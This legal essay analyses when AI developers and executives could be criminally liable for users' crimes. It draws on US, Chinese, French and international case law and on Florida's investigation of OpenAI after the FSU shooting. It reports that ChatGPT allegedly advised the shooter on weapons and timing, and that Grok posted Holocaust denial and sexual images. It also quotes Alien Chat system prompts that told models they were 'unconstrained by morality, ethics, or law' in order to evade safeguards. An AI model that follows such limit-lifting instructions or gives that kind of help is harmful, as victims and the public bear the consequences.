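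Even without such changes, superiors have reason to act after a system's first serious error. Zamani warns that commanders often lack the technical knowledge to predict what an autonomous weapon will do, so it is hard to say they should have known. This excuse is much weaker once the weapon has hit civilians. Spadaro argues that the first error may not be a war crime, because the operator did not intend it, but it puts the operator and the superior on notice. The superior may then have to take the weapon out of service until engineers correct it. In her view, the same reasoning can apply to the superiors of the people who design or program the weapon, provided those people go on to commit a crime themselves.

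## Domestic criminal law on assisting a crime and on reckless release

Most people who misuse an AI system are customers, and a company rarely has the authority over its customers that command responsibility requires. If a customer commits a crime with a chatbot's help, American prosecutors can charge the people behind the chatbot in two main ways. They can allege that those people aided and abetted the customer, or that they recklessly caused the harm by releasing the system.

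### An act and an intent

Federal law punishes anyone who aids or abets a crime as if they had committed it themselves. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that aiding and abetting requires an affirmative act that furthers the crime and an intent to facilitate it.

Justus Rosemond went with two other people to sell a pound of marijuana in a park. A buyer punched one of the sellers and ran off with the drugs, and one of the sellers fired several shots. Witnesses disagreed about who had fired, so prosecutors argued that Rosemond was guilty of an armed drug offence even if he hadn't. The US Supreme Court held that his part in the drug deal was enough of an act, because help with any part of a crime counts, however small. But his intent had to cover the whole crime, including the gun. This meant he had to know about the gun early enough to walk away, though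 he didn't have to want it there. The Court set the judgment aside because the trial judge had not told the jury this.

"Intent" is therefore closer to knowledge than the word suggests, at least for people who actively take part in a criminal scheme. In a footnote to the opinion, which Justice Elena Kagan wrote, the Court expressed no view on whether a gun shop owner could be guilty if he sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring how the criminal will use the gun. An AI company is much more like the gun shop than like Rosemond, so *Rosemond* leaves open the question that matters most to its executives.

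### Suppliers who know about misuse

The Supreme Court has said more about suppliers in civil cases. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an anti-terrorism law, arguing that the companies knew the group recruited on their platforms and did too little to stop it. The justices unanimously rejected the claim, holding that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". Without that limit, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote, ordinary merchants could be liable for any misuse of what they sell (quoted in Transnational Litigation Blog, *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*). In 2025 the Court applied similar reasoning when it rejected Mexico's suit against American gunmakers that allegedly knew some dealers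 were supplying traffickers.

The opinion in *Taamneh*, in an extract reproduced by the law firm Rieders Travis, describes the criminal and civil rules as roughly similar but not identical. It would be odd if a company could be convicted on weaker proof than a civil claimant needs, so the decision probably helps AI companies in criminal cases too. It is less clear how well its reasoning fits a chatbot. The Court thought the platforms had stood back and watched once their systems were running. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms "Passive Nonfeasance"?* criticises that description, and the criticism applies more strongly to a chatbot company because its product writes the advice.

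Sheppard (2026), in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, relies on *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California case about a man who ran a telephone answering service. Lauria knew that some of his customers were prostitutes, but he gave them no special treatment. The court held that knowingly serving them was not a crime unless he intended to further prostitution, which a stake in the business might have shown. Sheppard, a criminal law instructor, thinks AI developers would have much the same defence. But prostitution was a misdemeanour, and the court suggested that knowledge alone might be enough to convict someone who kept serving customers he knew were collecting ransoms or selling heroin. A developer who knew that a particular user was planning a murder therefore could not safely rely on the case.

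Executives can't always escape liability by avoiding the facts. In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court treated this as wilful blindness, which requires that the defendant believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and deliberately acted to avoid learning of it. As Arner (2011) explains in *A Summary of the Supreme Court's Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A*, the Court rejected a looser test of "deliberate indifference to a known risk". It was a patent case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* notes that the test could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

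Suppose an AI company's safety team tells its chief executive that some users appear to be planning attacks. If the executive orders the team to stop sending users' names because the names would create a duty to act, that looks like wilful blindness. Merely giving the team too few staff to review the conversations probably does not.

### Backpage and FedEx

Two federal prosecutions of companies that served criminals ended very differently. Backpage was a classified advertising site that federal prosecutors called the internet's leading forum for prostitution advertisements. In 2018 they indicted seven people connected with it, mainly under the Travel Act, which punishes using the mail or interstate facilities to promote certain illegal businesses. The Travel Act charges were not formally for aiding and abetting, but according to Just Security they require similar intent.

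According to the indictment, Backpage's staff removed explicit wording from advertisements before publishing them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's rules. The company limited how many reports it sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It also pursued the prostitution market after Craigslist, a competitor, closed its adult section.

Carl Ferrer, the chief executive, and Dan Hyer, the sales and marketing director, pleaded guilty and testified against their colleagues. In 2023 a jury convicted Scott Spear, the executive vice-president, and John Brunst, the chief financial officer, of conspiring to facilitate prostitution, and both later received ten-year sentences. The jury distinguished between individuals even with this much evidence of the company's purpose. It convicted the co-founder Michael Lacey of one count of money laundering but could not agree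 on most of the other charges against him, and it acquitted two managers who had worked on moderating the advertisements.

In 2014 prosecutors charged FedEx, but none of its executives, with conspiring to distribute controlled drugs. Its customers included online pharmacies that sold drugs to anyone who filled in a questionnaire. The indictment alleged that two federal agencies and Congress had warned FedEx, and that it kept shipping after learning that pharmacy operators had been arrested and convicted. UPS had settled similar allegations for $40 million, but FedEx went to trial before a judge without a jury.

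The Justice Department did not explain why it abandoned the case after four days. The judge had asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who had been in regular contact with FedEx and had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. No court ruled on whether FedEx's conduct was criminal, so the case is mostly evidence of what prosecutors thought they could prove.

Just Security attributes the different outcomes for Backpage and FedEx to how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and how much the company had built its business around them. Backpage's editing was useful mainly to people selling something illegal, while FedEx handled the pharmacies' parcels like anyone else's.

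A general-purpose chatbot falls between a parcel carrier and Backpage. It gives each user tailored advice, which is far more detailed help than carrying a parcel. But it offers that help to everyone, most users have lawful purposes, and no employee decides what the chatbot writes. The developer would look much more like Backpage if its staff had weakened the safeguards to keep scammers subscribed, or advertised the model to people who wanted to write malware.

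The Justice Department's stated policy also favours developers. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of its Criminal Division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime" and that developers of "neutral tools, with no criminal intent" should generally not be responsible for other people's misuse. He was speaking about cryptocurrency, but he said that the law is "technology neutral". Just Security reads the speech as a sign that federal charges against AI developers are unlikely without clear evidence of intent.

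That protection is limited. Two weeks before the speech, a federal jury had convicted Roman Storm, a developer of the cryptocurrency mixing service Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. Galeotti's policy also does not bind state prosecutors, and a state is conducting the main criminal investigation of an AI company over a user's crime.

### Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

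In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, then a student there, is charged with murder and attempted murder. On 21 April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI.

Uthmeier said Ikner had asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when he would find the most people on campus, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*. Sheppard adds that Ikner had asked the same day how the country would react to a shooting at the university. Court filings list more than 200 AI messages as evidence in the murder case.

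Florida's theory is that OpenAI may be an accomplice. Under Florida Statutes' *Principal in first degree* (2024), anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Florida's attorney general said in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*.

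With the announcement, the state published a list of the records it had demanded from OpenAI:

- policies and internal training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, from March 2024 to April 2026, with the dates of any changes
- policies for the same period on cooperating with the police and reporting possible crimes
- charts of executives, directors and senior managers, and lists of everyone working on ChatGPT, for three dates including the day of the shooting
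- the company's public statements about the shooting

Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, think the state is looking for evidence that OpenAI knew of a risk, made design choices despite it and told the public something different. They compare this to the evidence in a civil case in New Mexico, where a jury found Meta liable after hearing that the company had received repeated warnings about harm to children. The documents on the published list would be a modest start on such a case, showing who held which job and what the rules were. The list omits safety test results and emails about the decision to release a model, which are more likely to show what executives knew.

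In response, an OpenAI spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said the chatbot gave factual answers that were widely available online and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity" (Schneider 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). She said that after the shooting, the company contacted the police and gave them information about the suspect's account.

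Florida had announced no charges against OpenAI or its staff by the end of September 2026, when *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) still described an investigation into possible charges. By then Uthmeier had also brought the civil suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman. *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (WFSU News, 2026) reports that he had promised to seek new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products abet crimes. That promise suggests some doubt that the existing law is enough.

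WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* reports that Ikner's trial has moved from October 2026 to 8 June 2027. Prosecutors could charge an accomplice before then, because they must prove that someone committed the crime but do not need a prior conviction. They may prefer to wait, though, because the state is seeking the death penalty against Ikner, and his lawyers could use any claim that a company shares the blame.

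### Whether a chatbot's reply counts as help

Under Florida's standard jury instruction, which appears in the First District Court of Appeal's *Orinthid Jabbar Hayes v. State of Florida* (2013), the defendant must have done or said something that was intended to "incite, cause, encourage, assist or advise" the person who committed the crime, and that did so. Telling a gunman when a building is busiest is advice in the ordinary sense of the word. OpenAI's point that the information was public could support an argument that the replies made no difference. But it is not a complete answer, because a friend who looked up the same fact for a man he knew was planning a shooting would still be helping him.

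It is harder to say whose act the reply was. ChatGPT is not a person, so prosecutors would have to treat its words as OpenAI's, much as a Canadian tribunal did with Air Canada's chatbot in a civil case. No American court is known to have done this in a murder prosecution. Prosecutors could instead treat OpenAI's decision to release and run ChatGPT as the act of help. That decision was certainly the company's own act, but ChatGPT is a generic service to hundreds of millions of people, which raises the problem in *Taamneh* again.

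OpenAI would also have two defences that the gun shop owner lacks. One is the First Amendment, which protects much, but not all, speech about dangerous subjects. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), for example, a federal appeals court allowed relatives of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for that stage of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book, and OpenAI would not make a similar concession.

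The other defence is section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that others provide. It has an exception for federal criminal law but no general exception for state crimes, so OpenAI could raise it against Florida. ComplexDiscovery's *When AI Becomes Accomplice* notes that courts and scholars increasingly doubt whether section 230 covers AI-generated text. The doubt seems justified, because OpenAI's system wrote the answers to Ikner's questions.

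### Whose intent counts

Florida's instruction also requires that the defendant "had a conscious intent that the criminal act be done". This requirement is the greatest obstacle to the state's theory, because Ikner's intent does not count as the defendant's and ChatGPT has no intent in the legal sense. Sheppard would like the law to punish the functional equivalent of a guilty mind, but she does not say whom it should punish or how.

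The state must therefore show that someone at OpenAI wanted the shooting to happen, or at least knew about the plan and chose to keep helping. In its announcement, the state did not suggest that any employee read Ikner's conversations before the attack.

Uthmeier has described a much lower standard. He said investigators would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", and that people should be accountable if they knew such events might happen and still pursued profit. Knowing that something might happen is recklessness, and failing to do what one should have done may be only negligence. Ramsden and Loring likewise write that liability could rest on consciously ignoring clear risks. That is enough for some crimes, including manslaughter, but not for Florida's instruction on accomplices, which requires intent. Wilful blindness would not satisfy the instruction either,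 because it is a substitute for knowledge, not intent.

A February 2026 shooting in British Columbia, in which eight people died, comes closer to involving the kind of knowledge that prosecutors need. OpenAI had banned the alleged attacker's account months earlier, and the attacker opened another. The Wall Street Journal reported that the original account had alarmed staff enough for them to consider telling the police, but that the company decided against it. Identifiable people therefore apparently knew about one dangerous user. But closing an account hinders its owner rather than helping them, and staying silent is generally a crime only for someone with a legal duty to speak. OpenAI has since said it is strengthening its rules for referring users to the police.

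### How prosecutors could reach an officer

Florida's demand for organisation charts shows an interest in individuals, although Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports that Uthmeier spoke of possible criminal liability for the corporation. A chart would be strong evidence under *Park*, where the prosecution mainly has to prove the officer's authority. It would be much weaker evidence in a murder case, because no rule makes a chief executive an accomplice merely for holding the job.

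To convict an officer, the state would have to prove that officer's own act and intent. The clearest case would be against an officer who learned that a user was planning an attack and told staff to leave the account open and its safeguards off. An officer who approved ChatGPT's general policy on violent users would be far safer, even if the policy was bad, because the decision covered millions of conversations and the officer presumably did not want any of them to lead to murder.

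### Shanghai and Paris

Chinese prosecutors have gone further. In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai sentenced two developers of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, to prison for producing obscene material for profit, one for four years and the other for 18 months. The app had 116,000 registered users, about 24,000 of whom had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan ($520,000). According to ComplexDiscovery, the court examined 12,495 sections of conversation from 150 paying users and classified 3,618 (29 per cent) as obscene.

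The developers had built the app on other companies' models. The main evidence of their intent was the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. The prompt allowed explicit sexual content and told the model it could be "unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". The court concluded the developers had written the prompts to get around the models' safeguards.

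The defence says the prompts were meant to make conversations livelier and that the underlying models tended to produce explicit replies anyway. An appeals court postponed its hearing to get expert evidence on what had caused the obscene content, and the appeal was still undecided in early 2026. The cause is worth testing, because experts can run the same model with and without the disputed instructions and compare the results.

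Chinese prosecutors charged the developers with producing the material themselves, so they did not have to prove an accomplice's intent. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, objects that the developers were helpers and that nobody charged the users. Still, the evidence against the developers resembled the evidence against Backpage's staff, who had also adapted a service for an illegal use. The case offers little support for convicting a developer whose safeguards merely failed.

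France has a lower threshold for accomplices. Its Penal Code requires only that they knowingly help someone prepare or commit a crime, not that they want the crime to succeed. International courts are divided between a similar knowledge test and a stricter one that requires purpose. In 2023, France also made it a crime to knowingly run an online platform that allows illegal transactions, punishable by up to ten years in prison when an organised group commits it.

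French police arrested Pavel Durov, the chief executive of the messaging service Telegram, at an airport near Paris in August 2024. Investigating judges placed him under formal investigation on suspicion of the platform offence, complicity in distributing images of child sexual abuse, and refusing to give information to the authorities. Formal investigation means the judges saw serious or consistent evidence against him, but it is not a decision to hold a trial. Durov denies wrongdoing. He initially had to post bail of €5 million and stay in France. The judges lifted his last travel restrictions in November 2025, while the investigation continued.

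Paris prosecutors opened an investigation of the social network X in January 2025, initially over its recommendation algorithm. They later extended it to Holocaust denial, which is a crime in France, because Grok, the chatbot on X, had posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection. They also added sexual images of real people that users had made with Grok. In February 2026 they searched X's Paris office and summoned Elon Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews in April as the people who had managed the platform. X has called the investigation politically motivated. Neither this case nor the Telegram case had reached trial when prosecutors issued the summonses.

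These cases are the nearest European equivalent to a prosecution of an AI executive, and they depend heavily on notice. Telegram allegedly ignored official requests, and X knew about Grok's sexual images once several governments had complained. ComplexDiscovery reports that X then said it would block such images in countries where they are illegal, but that the block did not cover Grok's separate app and website. A French prosecutor could argue that anyone who approved that exception knew people would keep making illegal images there.

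### Charging the release itself

American prosecutors who cannot prove an intent to help a criminal can instead charge the company or its officers with recklessly causing a death. Florida's manslaughter law, for example, covers killing by "culpable negligence". Judges there instruct juries that this can include a course of conduct that the defendant should have known was likely to kill or seriously injure someone. This charge fits the case Uthmeier describes better than his accomplice theory does.

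The Ford Pinto trial is the best-known attempt to use this approach against a manufacturer. Prosecutors argued that Ford knew the car's fuel tank was dangerous and put cost before safety. Indiana's reckless homicide law had covered such cases for only about six weeks before the 1978 crash, so prosecutors had to concentrate on Ford's failure to warn owners or repair the cars during that time. Ford replied that a van had hit the Pinto so fast that other small cars would have burned too. The jury acquitted the company, and no executive was on trial.

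The acquittal helps AI companies less than it may appear, because of those unusual limits on the charge. The prosecution's focus on what Ford did after the sale could suit an AI case quite well. A carmaker has to find and recall its cars, whereas a company that hosts its own model can change or withdraw it in hours. If the company learned of a lethal fault and left the model running, it would struggle to blame the delay on logistics.

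The Tempe crash also followed an internal warning. Five days before the Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, a manager named Robbie Miller emailed executives and lawyers that the company's test cars were in accidents too often and that some backup drivers were poorly trained. The Information published his account that December, three months before prosecutors announced they had found no basis for charging Uber. Their letter gave little explanation, but a general warning about the whole programme evidently did not persuade them that Uber was criminally responsible for this death, particularly when a driver whose job was to watch the road had been watching television.

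*People v. Knoller* (2007) is the case most favourable to the prosecution. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two very large dogs in a San Francisco apartment building. People had warned her that the dogs had killed livestock and needed muzzles and training. The dogs had threatened people or other dogs, or been out of control, about 30 times, and she admitted she wasn't strong enough to hold them. She took them out without muzzles anyway, and the dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway.

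A jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder. The trial judge thought murder required her to know that death was highly probable, while an appeals court thought consciously risking serious injury was enough. The California Supreme Court rejected both views and required "awareness of engaging in conduct that endangers the life of another". The trial court later reinstated the murder conviction. Knoller's husband, who was absent during the attack, was convicted of involuntary manslaughter, so a person can be liable for keeping something dangerous even when someone else is in charge of it at the time.

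### What an AI prosecution would need

Just Security suggests that the closest AI equivalent to *Knoller* is a developer who receives repeated, credible warnings that a model is helping to cause specific and imminent harm, and chooses not to add practical, widely used safeguards. It considers the current risk of such charges low.

Prosecutors would have to show that the person on trial received the warnings. Knoller heard the warnings about the dogs herself and saw them lunge. At a large laboratory, a tester might write that a model gives usable advice on attacks, a manager might summarise this as a "moderate" risk, and the chief executive might see only a green mark on a launch checklist. Prosecutors would have to trace the warning through each of these steps. They would also have to show that it concerned danger to life. A report that a model is often rude or wrong would not be enough.

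They would then need to show that the executive rejected an alternative. Suppose three reports in two months describe a model coaching users through planned shootings, engineers have a filter ready that catches most such conversations, and the chief executive postpones it because it also blocks many harmless ones. That is a much stronger case than a claim that OpenAI should have invented a safer chatbot. The executive would argue that the product's benefits justified the risk, and a jury might well agree if the filter had serious drawbacks and the reports were few.

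Causation is easier to prove when a system does the damage without outside direction, as Knoller's dogs did. In misuse cases, another person has deliberately chosen to kill, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold people who contributed earlier responsible for the death. But in 2024, Michigan juries convicted Jennifer and James Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their son killed four students at his school. The parents had bought him a gun, and on the morning of the shooting the school showed them his drawing of a gun and a bleeding person. An appeals court had let the case go to trial because a jury could find the attack foreseeable.

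The Crumbleys knew their son and had seen his drawing, whereas an AI executive usually knows only that some users, out of hundreds of millions, will be dangerous. An executive is therefore most exposed to a manslaughter charge over a decision about a particular user whom staff have already identified, such as a decision to restore the account of someone who has described a planned attack.

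## Aiding and abetting in international criminal law

American prosecutors generally have to show that an accomplice intended to help a crime happen. The international tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda required only that accomplices knew their actions helped the crime. The Rome Statute appears to require more than knowledge. An executive who keeps serving an abusive army could therefore be guilty under the tribunals' standard but not under the Rome Statute.

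### The customary rule

Customary international law develops from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. The best-known statement of its rule on aiding and abetting comes from the trial of Anto Furundžija, who commanded a Bosnian Croat unit. In May 1993 he interrogated a woman while another soldier raped her. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 1998 that Furundžija's presence and continued questioning had encouraged the other soldier and contributed substantially to the crimes. It sentenced him to eight years for aiding and abetting those crimes and ten years for torture, to be served concurrently.

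To be liable under the *Furundžija* test, a helper must give practical assistance, encouragement or moral support that has a substantial effect on the crime. The helper must also know that these acts assist the crime.

The help does not have to cause the crime, so a software company could not defend itself simply by saying that the army would have bought the same service from a competitor. But the help must have a substantial effect on the crime, and running an army's payroll probably has too little effect on the torture of the army's prisoners. According to a judgment quoted by Case Matrix Network, the help can come before, during or after the crime, although help afterwards counts only if the helper had agreed to it beforehand.

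The helper does not have to want the crime to happen. Coco notes that even in a genocide case, it is enough for the helper to know that the perpetrators intend to destroy the group. The *Furundžija* judges also held that a helper need not know exactly which crime is planned. If he is aware that one of several crimes will probably be committed, and one of them is committed, he can be guilty.

The two tribunals have closed, so the customary rule now matters mainly in national courts that try international crimes or hear civil suits about them.

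### Whether the help must be aimed at the crime

For about a year, the Yugoslavia tribunal applied a much narrower rule. Momčilo Perišić became the Yugoslav Army's most senior officer in August 1993. His army sent soldiers and supplies to the Bosnian Serb army, which was besieging Sarajevo and later massacred Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica. Trial judges sentenced him to 27 years, mostly for aiding and abetting those crimes, but appeals judges acquitted him in February 2013.

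The ICTY's *Appeal Judgement Summary for Momčilo Perišić* (2013) explains that the majority required proof that Perišić's help was "specifically directed" towards the crimes. Other evidence may be enough to show this when a helper is close to the crime, but judges must consider the question explicitly when the helper is far away.

Perišić was far from the crimes, and the majority thought his aid had gone to the Bosnian Serbs' general war effort. They described the Bosnian Serb army as "an army fighting a war" rather than a purely criminal organisation. Yugoslavia's political leaders had adopted the policy of supporting that army before Perišić took office, and their meetings dealt with matters such as salaries and how much aid to send. Seconded soldiers and logistical support were compatible with lawful operations. The majority accepted that Perišić may have known about the crimes, but held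 that neither his knowledge nor the enormous scale of the aid proved specific direction.

This reasoning would protect most suppliers of general-purpose technology. According to an extract in IRMCT's *Specific direction*, the majority said that general assistance that could be used both lawfully and unlawfully would usually not be enough on its own. It contrasted Perišić with two men who supplied poison gas to Nazi concentration camps and also arranged for SS units to learn how to kill people with it. A cloud company that rents storage to an army looks more like Perišić than those two men, unless its engineers help soldiers use the storage for a crime.

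Other judges soon rejected the specific direction requirement. In September 2013 the appeals judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia. He had supplied arms, ammunition and fighters to rebels who murdered, raped and mutilated civilians. The judges held that customary law requires only a substantial effect and knowledge. The facts were also worse for Taylor than for Perišić, because the judges found that terrorising civilians was central to how the rebels fought. It was therefore difficult to support their war effort without supporting their crimes.

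In January 2014 a different group of appeals judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal decided *Šainović*, a case about the expulsion of Kosovo Albanians. One of the defendants, Vladimir Lazarević, commanded a corps in Kosovo and regularly inspected his troops, but the trial judges had not found that he was present at the crimes. By four votes to one, the appeals judges rejected *Perišić*. They reviewed trials held after the Second World War, national laws and international instruments, and concluded that specific direction had never been part of the customary rule.

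The change affected at least one other case, though Perišić's acquittal stood. Trial judges had applied specific direction in May 2013 when they acquitted Jovica Stanišić, the head of Serbia's State Security Service, and his colleague Franko Simatović. In 2015 the appeals judges, with two of the five dissenting on this point, ordered a new trial, which ended in convictions.

*Šainović* states the law better than *Perišić*. The *Perišić* majority insisted that specific direction concerned the helper's conduct, but they also treated his state of mind as possible evidence of it. If a lorryload of fuel could supply either a massacre or a lawful battle, it is hard to say what would direct it towards the massacre except the sender's intent. In practice, the requirement came close to a purpose test. *Losing direction* (Coco and Gal, 2014) also calls the *Perišić* approach controversial.

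The *Perišić* majority was reasonably concerned that credible reports of crimes could make every military supplier a suspect, since almost every army at war has soldiers who commit crimes. After *Šainović*, judges must address that concern by asking whether the help had a substantial effect and what the supplier knew. They have said little about how to apply those tests to something as general as computing power.

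### What "purpose" means in the Rome Statute

Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute covers a person who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, including by providing the means. Coco reads this as requiring an intention to assist the crime, though he notes that the requirement may apply only at the ICC. The article does not specify how large the contribution must be. Coco cites commentators who would require a substantial contribution at the ICC too, but the court's decisions are less clear.

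Lawyers disagree about what a helper's purpose must be. On the strictest reading, the helper must aim to facilitate the crime. ICC trial judges took this view in 2016, when they convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba and four associates of offences involving bribed witnesses. They said a helper's knowledge that his conduct would assist the offence was not enough. That case concerned interference with a trial rather than war crimes, but the judges were interpreting the same words.

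Some scholars, including James Stewart of the University of British Columbia, defend a looser reading, in which "purpose" applies to the helper's own act of assistance. The Statute's general rule on intent would then govern the consequences, and awareness that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events satisfies that rule. A supplier who deliberately provided a tool while virtually certain that soldiers would use it for torture could be guilty without wanting anyone to be tortured. But almost every supplier provides its products deliberately, so on this reading the word "purpose" adds very little.

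A profit motive does not settle the question under either reading. A contract killer works for money but still intends the victim to die. If a company earns a fee for each dissident its software identifies for a death squad, its executive has a commercial reason to want the software to succeed. Prosecutors could argue that the executive meant to make money by helping with the killings.

The harder case is a supplier who charges the same price whether or not the customer commits crimes. The legal scholar Douglass Cassel argues that facilitating the crime need not be the supplier's only or main purpose, and that judges can infer purpose from knowledge. In his example, someone sells gas for use in a gas chamber mainly to make money, but also wants the killing to continue so that the orders keep coming. This argument is persuasive when the customer has no other use for the product. It is much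 less persuasive for cloud storage sold to an army, which would probably keep paying for it if the crimes stopped. On the strict reading, an executive who knows about the crimes and doesn't care is probably not guilty under Article 25(3)(c).

### Contributing to a group's crime

Article 25(3)(d) is a greater risk for that indifferent executive. It covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a crime committed by a group acting with a common purpose. The contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or purpose, or know that the group intends to commit the crime. Under the second option, prosecutors do not have to prove that a supplier wanted to help.

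The leading case concerns Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, and an attack on the village of Bogoro in 2003. Prosecutors charged him as a principal perpetrator, but in 2014 a majority of the trial judges instead convicted him under Article 25(3)(d), largely because he had helped supply the attackers with weapons. They found that he knew the group intended to attack civilians, but acquitted him of rape and sexual slavery because prosecutors had not proved that those crimes were part of the common purpose. A supplier who knows that a unit plans to bomb a village is therefore not automatically liable for everything its soldiers do there.

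This provision also has limits that help suppliers. An army as a whole usually has lawful purposes, so prosecutors would probably have to identify a smaller group, such as an intelligence unit and the commanders who use its work. They would then have to show that the executive knew what this group intended.

The ICC prosecutor's office published a draft policy on cyber-enabled crimes in March 2025 and later adopted a final version. The policy treats digital technology as a means of committing or facilitating crimes already in the Rome Statute, and leaves ordinary cybercrime to national authorities. It makes technology suppliers more likely to be investigated, but a prosecutor's policy cannot change the mental state that Article 25 requires.

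### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military show how a supplier's knowledge can change within months. In May 2025 the company said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its Azure cloud service or AI products to target or harm people in Gaza. On 6 August, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Intelligence sources told the reporters that the recordings had helped officers choose bombing targets. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

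Microsoft opened a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including information about the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore decided to "cease and disable" certain subscriptions. Smith cited the principle that "we do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians". The decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel.

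Microsoft based this decision on its terms of service and did not admit to assisting a crime. Mass surveillance is not itself a crime under the Rome Statute, so a prosecutor would have to connect the recordings to one that is, such as persecution or a deliberate attack on civilians. No court has found that Microsoft or its executives aided such a crime.

Smith also said that the company had reviewed its own business records, not the customer's data. A cloud company can evidently learn a good deal about a customer from records such as how much storage it uses, which weakens any general claim that providers cannot know what their customers do. But this does not prove what Microsoft's executives knew before August, and under the customary rule liability requires knowledge, not just a failure to look.

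### Continue, restrict or end the service

Suppose another company supplies cloud storage and an AI search tool to an army. An intelligence unit uses them to find members of an ethnic minority, whom soldiers then detain and torture. The company signs the contract in January with no reason to expect this. In March its chief executive reads a credible newspaper investigation, and in May the company's own staff confirm that the unit uses the service to choose whom to detain.

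The table shows how the chief executive's position changes, assuming that prosecutors can prove the torture and that the search tool has a substantial effect on it. "Aimed help" means the specific direction requirement from *Perišić*, which later judges rejected.

| What the executive knows and does | Customary rule | Aimed help | Article 25(3)(c), strict reading | Article 25(3)(d), knowledge option |
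|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: signs the contract, with no warning | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| March: reads the report and continues during an inquiry | Unclear | Probably not guilty | Probably not guilty | Unclear |
| May: has confirmation and continues unchanged | Probably guilty | Probably not guilty | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty |
| May: has confirmation and approves a feature that finds the minority faster | Probably guilty | Probably guilty | Probably guilty | Probably guilty |
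| May: cuts off the unit but keeps the army's email running | Probably not guilty of later crimes | Not guilty of later crimes | Not guilty of later crimes | Probably not guilty of later crimes |
| May: ends every service | Not guilty of later crimes | Not guilty of later crimes | Not guilty of later crimes | Not guilty of later crimes |

The March decision is the hardest to judge, and much depends on how detailed the report is. If it says only that the army tortures prisoners, the executive has learned about the customer but not about the company's contribution. If it names the unit, describes the search tool and quotes soldiers who used it, the executive may already be aware that the service is probably assisting torture. A short, serious inquiry would support the defence that the executive did not yet know, but one that runs for a year while more evidence arrives would weaken it.

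The legal standard matters most in May. An executive who continues because the contract is valuable knows that the company is assisting torture but probably does not have that purpose. The customary rule and the knowledge option in Article 25(3)(d) could both cover that decision, but the strict reading of Article 25(3)(c) probably could not. If the executive approves a feature designed to find the victims faster, the choice of standard hardly matters, because that feature is strong evidence of purpose.

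Cutting off the unit is enough only if it stops the help. If the unit moves its work to another department's account, an executive who finds out and lets it continue is again knowingly helping. A late cut-off can also have less practical value. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 moved its recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, weeks before Microsoft announced its decision. In the example, an executive who ordered staff to help the unit transfer its files to another provider, knowing what they were for, would be giving new assistance.

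Ending the service also does not erase liability for earlier crimes. If soldiers tortured people with the tool's help in June and the company ended the service in July, the executive could still be liable for the June torture. But an executive who learned only in May about torture committed in February cannot be guilty of aiding it.

### When the model comes before the crime

A developer usually trains a model months or years before anyone uses it in a crime. The customary rule allows for that delay, but the helper must have the required knowledge when giving the help. Training a general-purpose model is therefore a poor basis for a charge, because at that stage the developer may not know who the customers will be, let alone what crimes they will commit.

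A long gap between the help and the crime can also weaken the evidence that one contributed to the other. The *Perišić* judges cited an earlier case in which a witness had seen a man unloading weapons six months before an attack. The gap made it less likely that the weapons were meant for that attack. Such gaps remained relevant after courts rejected the specific direction requirement, because they still affect what judges can infer about the help and the helper's knowledge.

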